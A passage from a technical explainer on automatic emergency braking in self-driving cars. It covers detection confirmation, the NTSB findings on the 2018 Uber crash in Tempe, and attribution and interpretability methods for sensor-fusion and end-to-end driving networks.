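| 35 m | 1.75 s | 0.25 | full braking |
| 30 m | 1.5 s | 0.13 | full braking |

Full braking starts at 35 m. If the brakes take 0.25 s to build up force, this is 5 m before the last point at which the system can send the command.

The second measure is useful because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A time to collision of 2.5 s gives a warning index of 0.94 at 10 m/s but only 0.31 at 30 m/s. The index also depends on the road surface. If the tyres allow only 5 m/s² of deceleration, the index falls to 0.25 at 50 m and light braking starts at once, while the time to collision is unchanged.

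An engineer can check all of this with a calculator. For example, Cleaveland and colleagues treat the system delay as negligible. Setting it to 0.25 s to account for brake build-up lowers the index by 0.125 at every distance and speed, so full braking starts at 40 m.

### What confirmation costs

The software can require several detections before it brakes, so that a single false one doesn't trigger braking. Pan and colleagues' rule normally requires detections in two or three consecutive lidar scans, at ten scans a second. The next table compares four such requirements, assuming that the network mistakes a harmless object for an obstacle in 1% of frames, that it detects a real obstacle in 90%, and that its errors in different frames are independent.

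| Detections required | Harmless object passes | Real obstacle passes | Least extra distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 90% | 0 m |
| 2 of 2 | 0.01% | 81% | 2 m |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 97% | 2 m |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 73% | 4 m |

Each added frame delays braking by 2 m at ten frames a second, or by 0.67 m at thirty. If the car has no margin left, braking 2 m too late means hitting the lorry at 20 km/h.

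The delay grows quickly when detection is unreliable. With a 50% chance of detection per frame, getting three detections in a row takes 14 frames on average. At ten frames a second, that is about 1.4 s, about twice the 0.66 to 0.79 s that the braking calculation leaves. Requiring detections in two out of three frames reduces this delay, since one missed frame does not restart the count.

Assuming independence overstates how well confirmation filters out false detections. If a false detection has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 1% × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the figure in the table. Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, note that consecutive detections are correlated because the weather and the car's position hardly change between them.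 In their detector model, the chance of detection therefore depends on the last three results as well as on distance.

In Pan and colleagues' system, the car skips the wait and brakes at once only if a newly detected object is already very close and blocks much of the corridor. Otherwise, the system keeps a separate count for each track, so the count restarts from zero if the tracker labels an already tracked object as new.

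### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driving system that Uber was still developing controlled the car, a Volvo XC90, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car approached at about 45 mph (20 m/s), the same speed as the car in the example.

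The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system reported no sensor faults. Its radar first registered the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 107 m away.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
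|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
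| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

Each time the classification changed, the system did not use the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Instead, it assumed that the object would move in a way typical of its new class. Vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and unknown objects would stay where they were. The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from the speed of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

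At 1.5 s before impact, the system planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 s that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 m/s². The software then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had introduced this pause because it was concerned about false alarms. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

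After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 s before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 s afterwards.

In addition to the one-second pause, Uber limited how quickly the car's deceleration could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. At that rate the car needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 s remained before impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that with this limit but without the pause, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

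The Volvo's factory-fitted AEB was switched off, as it always was when Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its AEB would have started braking 1.4 s before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports its results. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

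The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Further contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

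### Classifier errors and design errors

Classifiers like Uber's are usually learned, while the rules about old positions, assumed paths and delayed braking are design decisions that an engineer can each state in a sentence. On that division, the learned part's failure was that it did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle and kept changing its classification.

The other failures were in the written rules. The system tracked the woman's rough position for more than five seconds, and a few successive positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, however it classified her. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Once the system detected the emergency, the limits on braking meant it could do almost nothing.

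Old positions can be unreliable after a sudden change of class, because the tracker may have matched a detection to the wrong object. A speed calculated from two different objects could trigger a false activation. But the software could have kept the positions and treated them as less certain.

An engineer could have found this flaw without a car or a neural network by feeding the software a series of positions that cross the road, changing the label every few frames, and checking the predicted path. The classifier has no equivalent test, so an engineer can only measure how often it mislabels people with bicycles in recordings.

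Uber later changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the pause even if braking could only soften an impact. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's AEB switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the car has more time to check a detection.

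According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original impact and started braking more than 4 s before it. Since Uber had changed the classification as well as the rules, the result does not show whether the new rules alone would have been enough.

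### What the written stages inherit from the network

Engineers can read and test association, the Kalman filter, the corridor test, the brake thresholds and the confirmation count as they would ordinary software. Given the same detections, these steps produce the same command, so an engineer can replay a log and find the step that went wrong. MathWorks' tools turn the controller into C code, which engineers can compile and run in simulation to check that it behaves like the original design. Path prediction can be checked in the same way only if it follows written rules, as Uber's apparently did. If a trained network predicts the paths, it is as hard to inspect as the detector.

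Tests of the written stages also depend on what the engineer assumes about the network's errors. Pan and colleagues simulated 200,000 encounters with a braking vehicle and 200,000 with an object crossing the road. To imitate imperfect tracking, they added independent random errors to the positions and speeds. This tests the rule against scattered errors, but not against a lorry that the network misses for ten frames in a row, or one it consistently places in the next lane.

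Even a correct braking rule cannot make up for a detector that misses the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues tested their rule in 500 runs of the driving simulator CARLA. In each run, a car travelled at 20 m/s towards a stationary Toyota 50 m ahead, using a network called YOLO11 to detect the Toyota in camera images. The car crashed in 330 runs. The rule brakes only while the network detects the obstacle, so the car releases its brakes in every frame where the network misses it.

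In the 2021 experiment, Cleaveland and colleagues required two detections out of three, and the car crashed in only 20 of 300 runs. The lower crash rate can't be attributed to the filter alone, because they also used a different network and started the car 160 m away, which gave it another 5.5 s to detect the obstacle. The braking formulas were the same in both experiments, so an engineer who checked only those formulas could not have predicted either crash rate.

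## Why a fused detection is hard to explain, and what attribution methods recover

An auditor can trace a conventional braking rule from its written requirement to the code and then to a test. For the rule with two thresholds, the requirement is that the car must brake fully when the time to collision is at most 2 s and the warning index is at most 0.25. One line of code checks both conditions. A test places a simulated lorry 36 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s and checks that the car brakes lightly, then moves the lorry to 35 m and checks that the car brakes fully.

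Engineers call this traceability, and it works in both directions. An engineer can trace a failed test back to the faulty line of code and the requirement behind it. If someone changes the threshold from 0.25 to 0.3, the records show which tests to repeat. Engineers can also see when a requirement has no test or a line of code has no requirement.

### What a fusion network lacks

An auditor has much less to follow in a network. The requirement to detect pedestrians has no complete definition, and the labelled training examples don't settle how the network will treat a person pushing a bicycle or a child half hidden behind a van. No part of the network contains a rule about pedestrians, because the same trained values help produce the scores for pedestrians, lorries and traffic cones.

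Test coverage also says little about how thoroughly a detector has been tested. For ordinary code, engineers measure how many of the program's branches a set of tests has run. A typical detector performs the same multiplications and additions for every scene, so one picture of an empty road runs nearly all of its code.

Fusion also makes a detection harder to explain because it mixes the sensors' data. After BEVFusion's first convolution on the merged grid, every number can depend on both sensors, and each later layer mixes them further. Some networks learn how much weight to give each sensor at each location, but in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) call those weights "neither characterized nor auditable".

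Retraining changes the whole network at once, so fixing one fault may alter its behaviour anywhere. An engineer who edits one line of code, by contrast, can often argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. After Zhang and colleagues retrained BEVFusion to handle missing sensors, for example, it scored lower than before with all sensors working.

Decisions are even harder to trace in end-to-end driving models, which are trained to turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that these models lack the interfaces where engineers used to test each module. Debugging becomes a costly cycle of collecting data and retraining, guided mainly by best guesses.

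Attribution methods are meant to show part of how a network's inputs led to a detection. They assign a share of the network's output to each input, such as a sensor or an image pixel.

### Splitting a prediction between sensors

In *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) divide the output of a trained fusion network into a camera part, a radar part, a lidar part and a remainder, without changing the network. They are a different team from the developers of RAF.

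It relies on a property of linear functions, which only multiply their inputs by fixed numbers and add the results. If an engineer feeds such a function the camera data and the radar data separately, the two outputs add up to the output for both together. Much of a network works this way. The main exceptions are activation functions, simple operations that follow most layers. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the camera supplies 2 and the radar −3, ReLU gives 2 and 0 separately, which add up to 2, but it gives 0 for their sum of −1.

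To get round this, the method first runs the network on the real data from all sensors. At each activation it records the ratio

*c* = output / input

For ReLU, the ratio is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The method then replaces every activation with multiplication by its recorded ratio. The resulting frozen network is linear and, for this one scene, produces exactly the same output as the original.

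Normalisation layers rescale features to a standard range. Some use averages and spreads fixed during training, so they are already linear apart from a constant. Others compute the spread from the current scene, so the method records that value and freezes it too.

Finally, the method passes the camera features, the radar features and the network's built-in constants through the frozen network separately. The constants produce the remainder, which Park and colleagues call the bias part. For a camera-radar network,

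output = camera part + radar part + bias part

The procedure takes two runs of the network. It starts at the layer where the network first combines the sensors' features, so the camera part includes everything the camera's own network does before that layer.

A single neuron is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it computes

max(0, camera + radar − 1.5)

and both inputs are 1. The sum inside the brackets is 0.5, and so is the output, which makes the ratio 1. The decomposition therefore assigns 1 to the camera, 1 to the radar and −1.5 to the bias. These add up to 0.5, as they should.

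### What the swap test measures

Park and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes with versions of SimpleBEV, a network that marks which cells of a bird's-eye-view grid contain vehicles. They replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene and compared each sensor's part before and after. The replaced sensor's part should change a lot, and the other sensor's part should stay the same. The table gives the correlation between each part before and after the replacement, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

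| Network | Sensor replaced | Its own part | The other sensor's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Camera and radar | camera | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Camera and lidar | lidar | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Camera and lidar | camera | 0.44 | 1.00 |

Without any freezing, the camera-radar network did much worse. The camera part's correlation was 0.76 after a radar swap, and the radar part's was only 0.22 after a camera swap.

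The method guarantees the perfect scores. The test keeps the ratios from the original scene after the swap, and the calculation of the camera part uses no radar data, so replacing the radar data cannot change it. In the single neuron, suppose the new radar value is 0. The neuron switches off and outputs 0, so the camera contributes nothing to its output. The test keeps the old ratio of 1 and still gives the camera a part of 1. A score of 1.00 therefore confirms that the calculation keeps the sensors apart, but it is not evidence that the original network does.

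Another problem is that the bias part uses no sensor data directly, yet Park and colleagues found that it could still pick out some vehicles. They trace this mainly to the frozen activations. The real scene determines which neurons are on or off, so this pattern carries information about where the vehicles are, and the constants take on the pattern as they pass through the network. Some sensor information therefore ends up in the bias part, where it is not attributed to either sensor.

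An engineer could divide the bias between the sensors in several ways. Park and colleagues tried dividing it equally, giving it to the sensor that switched a neuron on, and splitting it in proportion to the size of each sensor's signal. The choice affects the results. Dividing the constants from one kind of normalisation layer equally, instead of keeping them separate, raised the radar part's correlation after a radar swap from 0.15 to 0.50. The parts add up to the same output under every method, so checking the total can't show which method is correct.

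Attention is even harder to attribute, because it multiplies features together. Suppose a network multiplies (2 from the camera + 1 from the radar) by (3 from the camera + 4 from the radar) to get 21. The camera alone contributes 2 × 3 = 6, and the radar alone contributes 1 × 4 = 4. The remaining 11 comes from multiplying one sensor's values by the other's. When Park and colleagues applied their method to CRN, a camera-radar network with attention, they put these mixed terms in the bias part and left their proper treatment to future work. MambaFusion and other recent networks also use attention, so this gap affects many of the designs an auditor would want to examine.

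### Which sensor caused the braking?

A more obvious way to find a sensor's share is to remove the sensor and measure how much the output changes. In the neuron above, removing either the camera or the radar leaves max(0, 1 − 1.5), so the output falls from 0.5 to 0. This method gives each sensor a share of 0.5, whereas the decomposition gives each a share of 1.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The decomposition keeps the neuron switched on and shows the amounts that went into the sum, whereas removing a sensor lets the neuron switch off and shows what the output would have been without that sensor. The two removal effects add up to 1.0, twice the actual output, because removing either sensor reduces the output to zero, so each is credited with all of it.

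A third method, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It adds the sensors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the output when it is added. In this neuron, the first sensor added contributes nothing and the second raises the output by 0.5, so each sensor averages 0.25 over the two orders.

The next table compares the methods for three neurons, again with both inputs at 1.

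| Neuron | Output | With one sensor only | Drop when one is removed | Decomposition (camera, radar, bias) | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, camera + radar − 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1, −1.5 | 0.25 |
| max(0, camera + radar − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1, 1, −0.5 | 0.75 |
| min(1, camera + radar) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose the car brakes when the output is at least 0.5. The neuron in the top row needs both sensors to trigger braking, while the one in the middle row needs only one. The decomposition gives the camera and the radar the same parts in both cases, so those parts do not show whether the car would still brake after losing a sensor.

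Removal has the opposite weakness. In the bottom row, either sensor alone is enough for the full output, which is the redundancy designers hope to get from fusion. Removing one sensor therefore changes nothing, and this would suggest that neither matters.

The answer to "Which sensor caused the braking?" therefore depends on what the auditor will use it for. The auditor needs removal to check that one failed sensor will not cause a missed object. Decomposition is better suited to showing what evidence the network added up in a particular scene. If a false activation required both sensors, it makes little sense to blame one of them.

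### Removing sensors from real networks

Removing a sensor from a full network also gives the network an unusual input, so the drop in performance may not reflect only the loss of that sensor's information. Standard BEVFusion collapses without lidar, and someone who treated that collapse as a measure of lidar's contribution would conclude that the cameras contribute nothing.

Less drastic tests contradict that conclusion. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), BEVFusion with clear cameras and 90% of the lidar blocked consistently outperformed a network that had only the blocked lidar. Performance also depends heavily on the type of fault. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports an mAP for BEVFusion of 67.9 with undamaged data and between 12.4 and 50.3 under simulated lidar faults.

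Removing a sensor is more informative if the network was trained on some inputs with sensors missing, as MambaFusion was. Narayanan and colleagues measured its scores without cameras or without lidar. Because they had trained it for these conditions, the scores are less likely to reflect errors caused by unfamiliar input.

Comparing a fusion network with a separately trained camera-only network is not a substitute for attribution. If the fusion network finds a lorry that the camera-only network misses, Park and colleagues call it a clear error to credit the radar, because the two networks learned from different inputs. The fusion network may have learned to use the camera differently.

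### Shapley values with three sensors

Shapley values avoid some of the problems with single removals, because they take every combination of sensors into account. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) gives the formula with each type of sensor as a player in a game. For *p* sensors, the value of sensor *j* is

*φ*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] · [val(*S* with *j*) − val(*S*)]

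The sum runs over every set *S* of the other sensors, |*S*| is the number of sensors in the set, and val(*S*) is the output with only those sensors. With three sensors, the weight is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 when it has one sensor and 1/3 when it has two.

Suppose a network gives a stopped lorry these confidence scores, which are invented:

| Sensors available | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| camera | 0.20 |
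| radar | 0.10 |
| lidar | 0.30 |
| camera and radar | 0.60 |
| camera and lidar | 0.55 |
| radar and lidar | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.80 |

The camera raises the score by 0.20 on its own, by 0.50 when it joins the radar, by 0.25 when it joins the lidar and by 0.40 when it joins both. Its Shapley value is therefore

0.20/3 + 0.50/6 + 0.25/6 + 0.40/3 = 0.325

The same calculation gives 0.275 for the lidar and 0.200 for the radar, and the three values add up to 0.80. *Sensor Importance towards Observability Degree via Shapley Values* (2025) calls this property efficiency and lists it as one of the four rules that only Shapley values satisfy together.

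The shares are not a reliable guide to braking, even though they add up neatly. If the threshold is 0.5, the lorry still counts as detected without lidar, when the score is 0.60, but not without the camera, when it is 0.40. The shares of 0.275 and 0.325 don't show that difference. An engineer who already has all eight scores would learn more about the car's behaviour from them than from the shares.

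The formula also does not define "without lidar". The engineer might set the lidar data to zero, use an average or substitute readings from another scene, and each choice gives different values. Some choices produce impossible inputs. Cao and colleagues give the example of a distant pedestrian whose lidar points are replaced by the hundreds that a nearby lorry returns. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attribution results, tells researchers to report such problems when inputs are correlated, as camera and lidar data of the same lorry are.

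Park and colleagues compared their decomposition with SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. After a radar swap, the camera's SHAP share had a correlation of 0.69 with its original value. Combining SHAP with their own method raised this to 0.94. They consider the higher correlation better because they want each sensor's share to be independent of the other sensor. But in the single neuron, the camera's contribution depends on the radar, so a method that correctly reports this dependence scores lower.

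### Heat maps

Heat maps attribute a detection to parts of the image, colouring the pixels that mattered most. Some methods, such as Grad-CAM, calculate importance from the network's internal signals. Others, such as D-RISE, hide random parts of the image thousands of times and record how much the detection weakens.

An attribution map can look convincing and still be wrong, because it may highlight what a person would look at when the network used something else. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, note that researchers almost always judge maps for image segmentation by whether they look plausible. Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, much as SimpleBEV does for grid cells.

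*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can label where an object is, but not which evidence a network relied on. Measuring how well a heat map overlaps with the object therefore does not show whether the map is accurate. Suppose a detector recognises lorries by the dark shadow underneath. An accurate heat map would highlight the shadow and score badly for missing the lorry, while an inaccurate one that highlighted the lorry would score well and conceal the detector's reliance on the shadow.

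Researchers have therefore devised tests that do not depend on how an attribution map looks. One test replaces the network's trained values with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. If the map stays the same, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test and found that some methods fail it, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). The same paper describes an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than a random ranking.

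Attribution maps can also mislead when applied to driving networks. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites research in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the driving network had not used. To address this, the paper proposes a model that produces written reasons along with its driving commands, but those reasons can also differ from the model's actual computation.

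The most common test of faithfulness is deletion. The tester removes pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and measures how quickly the detection weakens. If the map is faithful, the detection should collapse early, leaving a small area under the curve of detection strength against pixels removed. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, applied this test to a camera detector, YOLOv8s, on 300 pedestrians from each of two sets of driving recordings, PIE and JAAD. D-RISE had an average area of 0.112, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, a faster method that needs only one run of the network, so D-RISE was clearly more faithful by this measure.

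But the measure depends strongly on the detector's initial confidence. Suppose two detections weaken steadily to zero during the test, one from a strength of 0.2 and the other from 0.8. Their average strengths are 0.1 and 0.4, so the stronger detection scores four times worse although both maps worked equally well. Florez-Zela found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between detection strength and the D-RISE scores. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the third of pedestrians with the lowest confidence and 0.200 for the third with the highest. Taken at face value, these areas would mean that the explanations were most faithful for the pedestrians the detector was least confident about.

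Even among detections of similar strength, D-RISE scored 0.034 to 0.048 worse on the PIE recordings than on the JAAD recordings over the middle range of strengths. Florez-Zela concludes that engineers should check the quality of explanations separately for each operating domain before using them in a safety case. Heat maps that tested well on sunny suburban streets may be less reliable at night in a city.

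A more basic limit for emergency braking is that this kind of heat map can only explain a detection, so it cannot show why the detector missed an object entirely, which is what an auditor most needs to understand. Florez-Zela lowered the confidence threshold to 0.001 to keep very weak detections, but the study still left out pedestrians who produced no matching detection.

D-RISE also takes too much computation to monitor a car that has about a second to decide whether to brake, though it is practical for investigating a single crash afterwards. The study hid parts of the image 2,000 times for each map and repeated this five times for each pedestrian.

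### Looking for concepts inside the network

Heat maps show which parts of the input influenced a network's output, but not what the network recognised there. Some researchers look inside the network for features that represent recognisable things, such as a car ahead or a red light. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. They then name each pattern by looking at the scenes in which it is strongest.

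Motzkus and Bernhard tried this on GTRS, an end-to-end model that rates possible paths separately on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Their dictionary had 256 patterns, with up to 64 active at once, and reproduced over 99% of the variation in the model's internal numbers. Inserting the dictionary into the model still lowered its driving score from 0.524 to about 0.497, so the lost variation had some effect on driving.

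Several patterns in the model responded to a car ahead. As expected, they affected the collision ratings, and more strongly for paths that would hit the car. But one of them also affected the traffic-light rating. Cars often stop in front at junctions, and the model had apparently learned to use a close car as a clue about traffic lights, which could fail at an empty junction.

The researchers then switched off three patterns that seemed harmful. The driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. Progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving. The experiment still shows that these patterns affect the model's choices, which a heat map alone cannot show.

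Their work also exposed a weakness of attribution that matters for braking. Attribution methods are best at finding evidence that is present, but a high traffic-light rating means the model detected no sign of a violation, and a road without traffic lights gets the top rating. A decision not to brake often rests on the absence of an obstacle in the same way, so a heat map has nothing obvious to highlight.

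Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, used edited images to test whether the names of such patterns fit. They changed a green light to red, or added a stop sign or a pedestrian, without altering anything else. In one scene, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop, and a few patterns shifted strongly. The researchers then increased individual patterns by hand to see whether the model braked as the edits would suggest. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a pattern's response to the image and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

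Groups of patterns also identified whether the car was going straight, left or right with 98.3% accuracy. This result is weaker than it looks, because the model receives the intended direction as an input and its internal numbers would almost certainly contain it. The camera image alone explained 14.3% of the variation in the patterns, and its interactions with the other inputs explained another 18.5%.

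Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, compared seven kinds of dictionary for breaking a model's internal numbers into features. They tested them on three models that predict how a scene will develop and plan a path through it. The dictionaries that reproduced the internal numbers most accurately were not always the most meaningful. One captured 68.0% of the variation but scored 0.24 for locating objects and roads, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another captured 66.8% and scored 0.34. The best dictionary scored only 0.35.

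Tao and colleagues also changed individual patterns in two simulated scenes in which a model would otherwise have hit a lorry or a van. Strengthening a pattern linked to cars prevented one collision, and removing a pattern linked to roads prevented the other. The changes were about 10 and 2.5 times as large as the model's original signal. Changes this large can show that a pattern is able to alter the path, but they are weak evidence that it caused the original collision, especially as the researchers chose both scenes and searched for changes that worked.

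All three studies used camera-based models, so they don't show whether the same methods can find recognisable concepts in merged radar and lidar features. A dictionary also applies only to the exact network it was trained on. If that network is retrained, researchers would have to build a new dictionary and name its patterns again.

### Does a braking system need an explanation?

Explanations can reveal faults that testing misses. Suppose that 95% of the stopped vehicles in a developer's recordings have their brake lights on, and that the network has learned to rely on those lights. It could score well on test recordings from the same source and still miss a lorry parked with its lights off. More tests of the same kind would not help much, but an explanation that showed the network's reliance on brake lights would reveal the danger before a crash.

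Explanations also help developers repair a network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, note that some researchers check the conditions in which a network works instead of trying to understand it. This tells a developer when to trust the network but does little to explain why it failed. Their network, InterFuser, produces a readable map of nearby objects alongside its planned path, and a hand-written controller uses the map to limit the car's speed. An engineer can see whether a lorry is missing from the map, but finding out why the network left it out is as hard as before.

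The opposing argument is that safety depends on what the car does. NHTSA's rule sets out how a car must perform in track tests and leaves the method of detection to the manufacturer. A correct explanation also does not make a decision correct. Park and colleagues warn of "misleading reassurance", because a clear account of how much each sensor contributed can make people trust a wrong detection. Researchers check explanations by swapping data, deleting pixels or editing images and seeing how the network responds. If an explanation is only as reliable as those tests, an auditor might do better to test the braking directly.

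Cao and colleagues run a camera detector and a lidar detector separately and record which objects each one finds, partly because an explanation of one network's internal weights does not apply to a network with a different design.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the tests cover the conditions in which the car will drive. If they do, measured performance is enough to decide whether the car is safe, and an explanation mainly helps the developer improve it. If they do not, the auditor needs another reason to believe that the network will work in untested conditions. A reliable explanation could provide that reason, but current methods are far from reliable. An auditor can use them to find a suspicious shortcut, as Motzkus and Bernhard did, but finding none is poor evidence that none exists.

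The most defensible use of attribution methods is to suggest what to test next. For the lorry with a confidence score of 0.4, an engineer could run the network again without each sensor in turn and find that the score rises to 0.7 without lidar. That would suggest the lidar data is lowering the score, perhaps because the lorry's dark trailer reflects few laser pulses. The engineer could then collect recordings of dark trailers at 30 to 50 m and measure how often the network misses them. If it misses dark trailers far more often than pale ones at the same distances, the developer has found a real defect, whether or not the first explanation was exactly right.

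## Networks that drive directly, and the separate brakes that check them

The search for the fault with dark trailers began with a confidence score of 0.4 for the lorry. An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into a planned path and does not have to produce such a score.

### What an auditor loses

The chipmaker NVIDIA describes such a model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in images from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with the car's recent motion. It outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds as 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with an acceleration and a curvature. Emergency braking would appear as a run of accelerations near −8 m/s². The model has learned from recorded driving which accelerations usually go with which images, and no line of code compares a time to collision with a threshold.

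| Auditor's question | Record in a staged system | Record in a purely end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system detect the lorry? | detection and confidence score | none |
| Where did it place the lorry, and at what speed? | track | none |
| Was the lorry in the car's way? | result of the corridor test | none |
| Why did braking start at that moment? | time to collision and threshold | none |
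| What did the car plan to do? | brake command | path and accelerations |

With a purely end-to-end model, an auditor can see that the planned path runs through a lorry, but not whether the network failed to detect the lorry, put it in the next lane or misjudged the braking distance. After the Tempe crash, investigators could separately identify that the system kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, discarded her earlier positions and paused for one second before responding. A purely end-to-end model would have left them only the sensor data and a planned path that changed too late.

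An end-to-end model also benefits from having no separate stages, because it can slow down a little on weak evidence, whereas a staged system discards a lorry that scores below the threshold. It has no hand-written rule like the one that made Uber's software discard old positions.

Vehicle regulations are still written for separate functions. Tesla says in *Article 39*, its evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that the way the network chooses a path is incompatible with rules-based, deterministic regulation. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says some of the exemptions in the approval exist because the law does not fully fit a system that works as a single entity.

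### What companies use

Tesla's system is driver assistance, so a driver has to supervise it. It watches the road with eight cameras. AEB is a separate function that also depends on the cameras. According to Tesla's manual, *Collision Avoidance Assist*, AEB is switched on every time the car starts and is active between about 5 and 200 km/h.

Tesla counts AEB activations while Full Self-Driving is engaged, so AEB must stay active in that mode. In North America, the activation rate was 74 to 84% lower than in manually driven Teslas with the same safety features. Tesla takes this as a sign of fewer imminent collisions. That is plausible, but the count leaves out obstacles that both systems miss, and the comparison does not control for weather, traffic density or time of day. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, also says in *Explanation of European type approval Tesla* that the American and European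 versions of the software are not comparable.

NVIDIA supplies the driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani writes that the software pairs an end-to-end model with a parallel "classical safety stack", and that the car uses several kinds of sensor. NVIDIA expected the system to reach US roads by the end of 2026 and has announced a similar combination for the Mercedes S-Class. The CLA earned the highest overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, whose tests include AEB. That score covers the whole car, so it does not show which of the two systems did the braking.

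Waymo's driverless cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects purely end-to-end models because engineers cannot easily understand their failures. Waymo does train its own model end to end, but according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model also outputs explicit objects and road features, which other software can check while the car is driving. A separate validation layer examines every proposed path and can block it.

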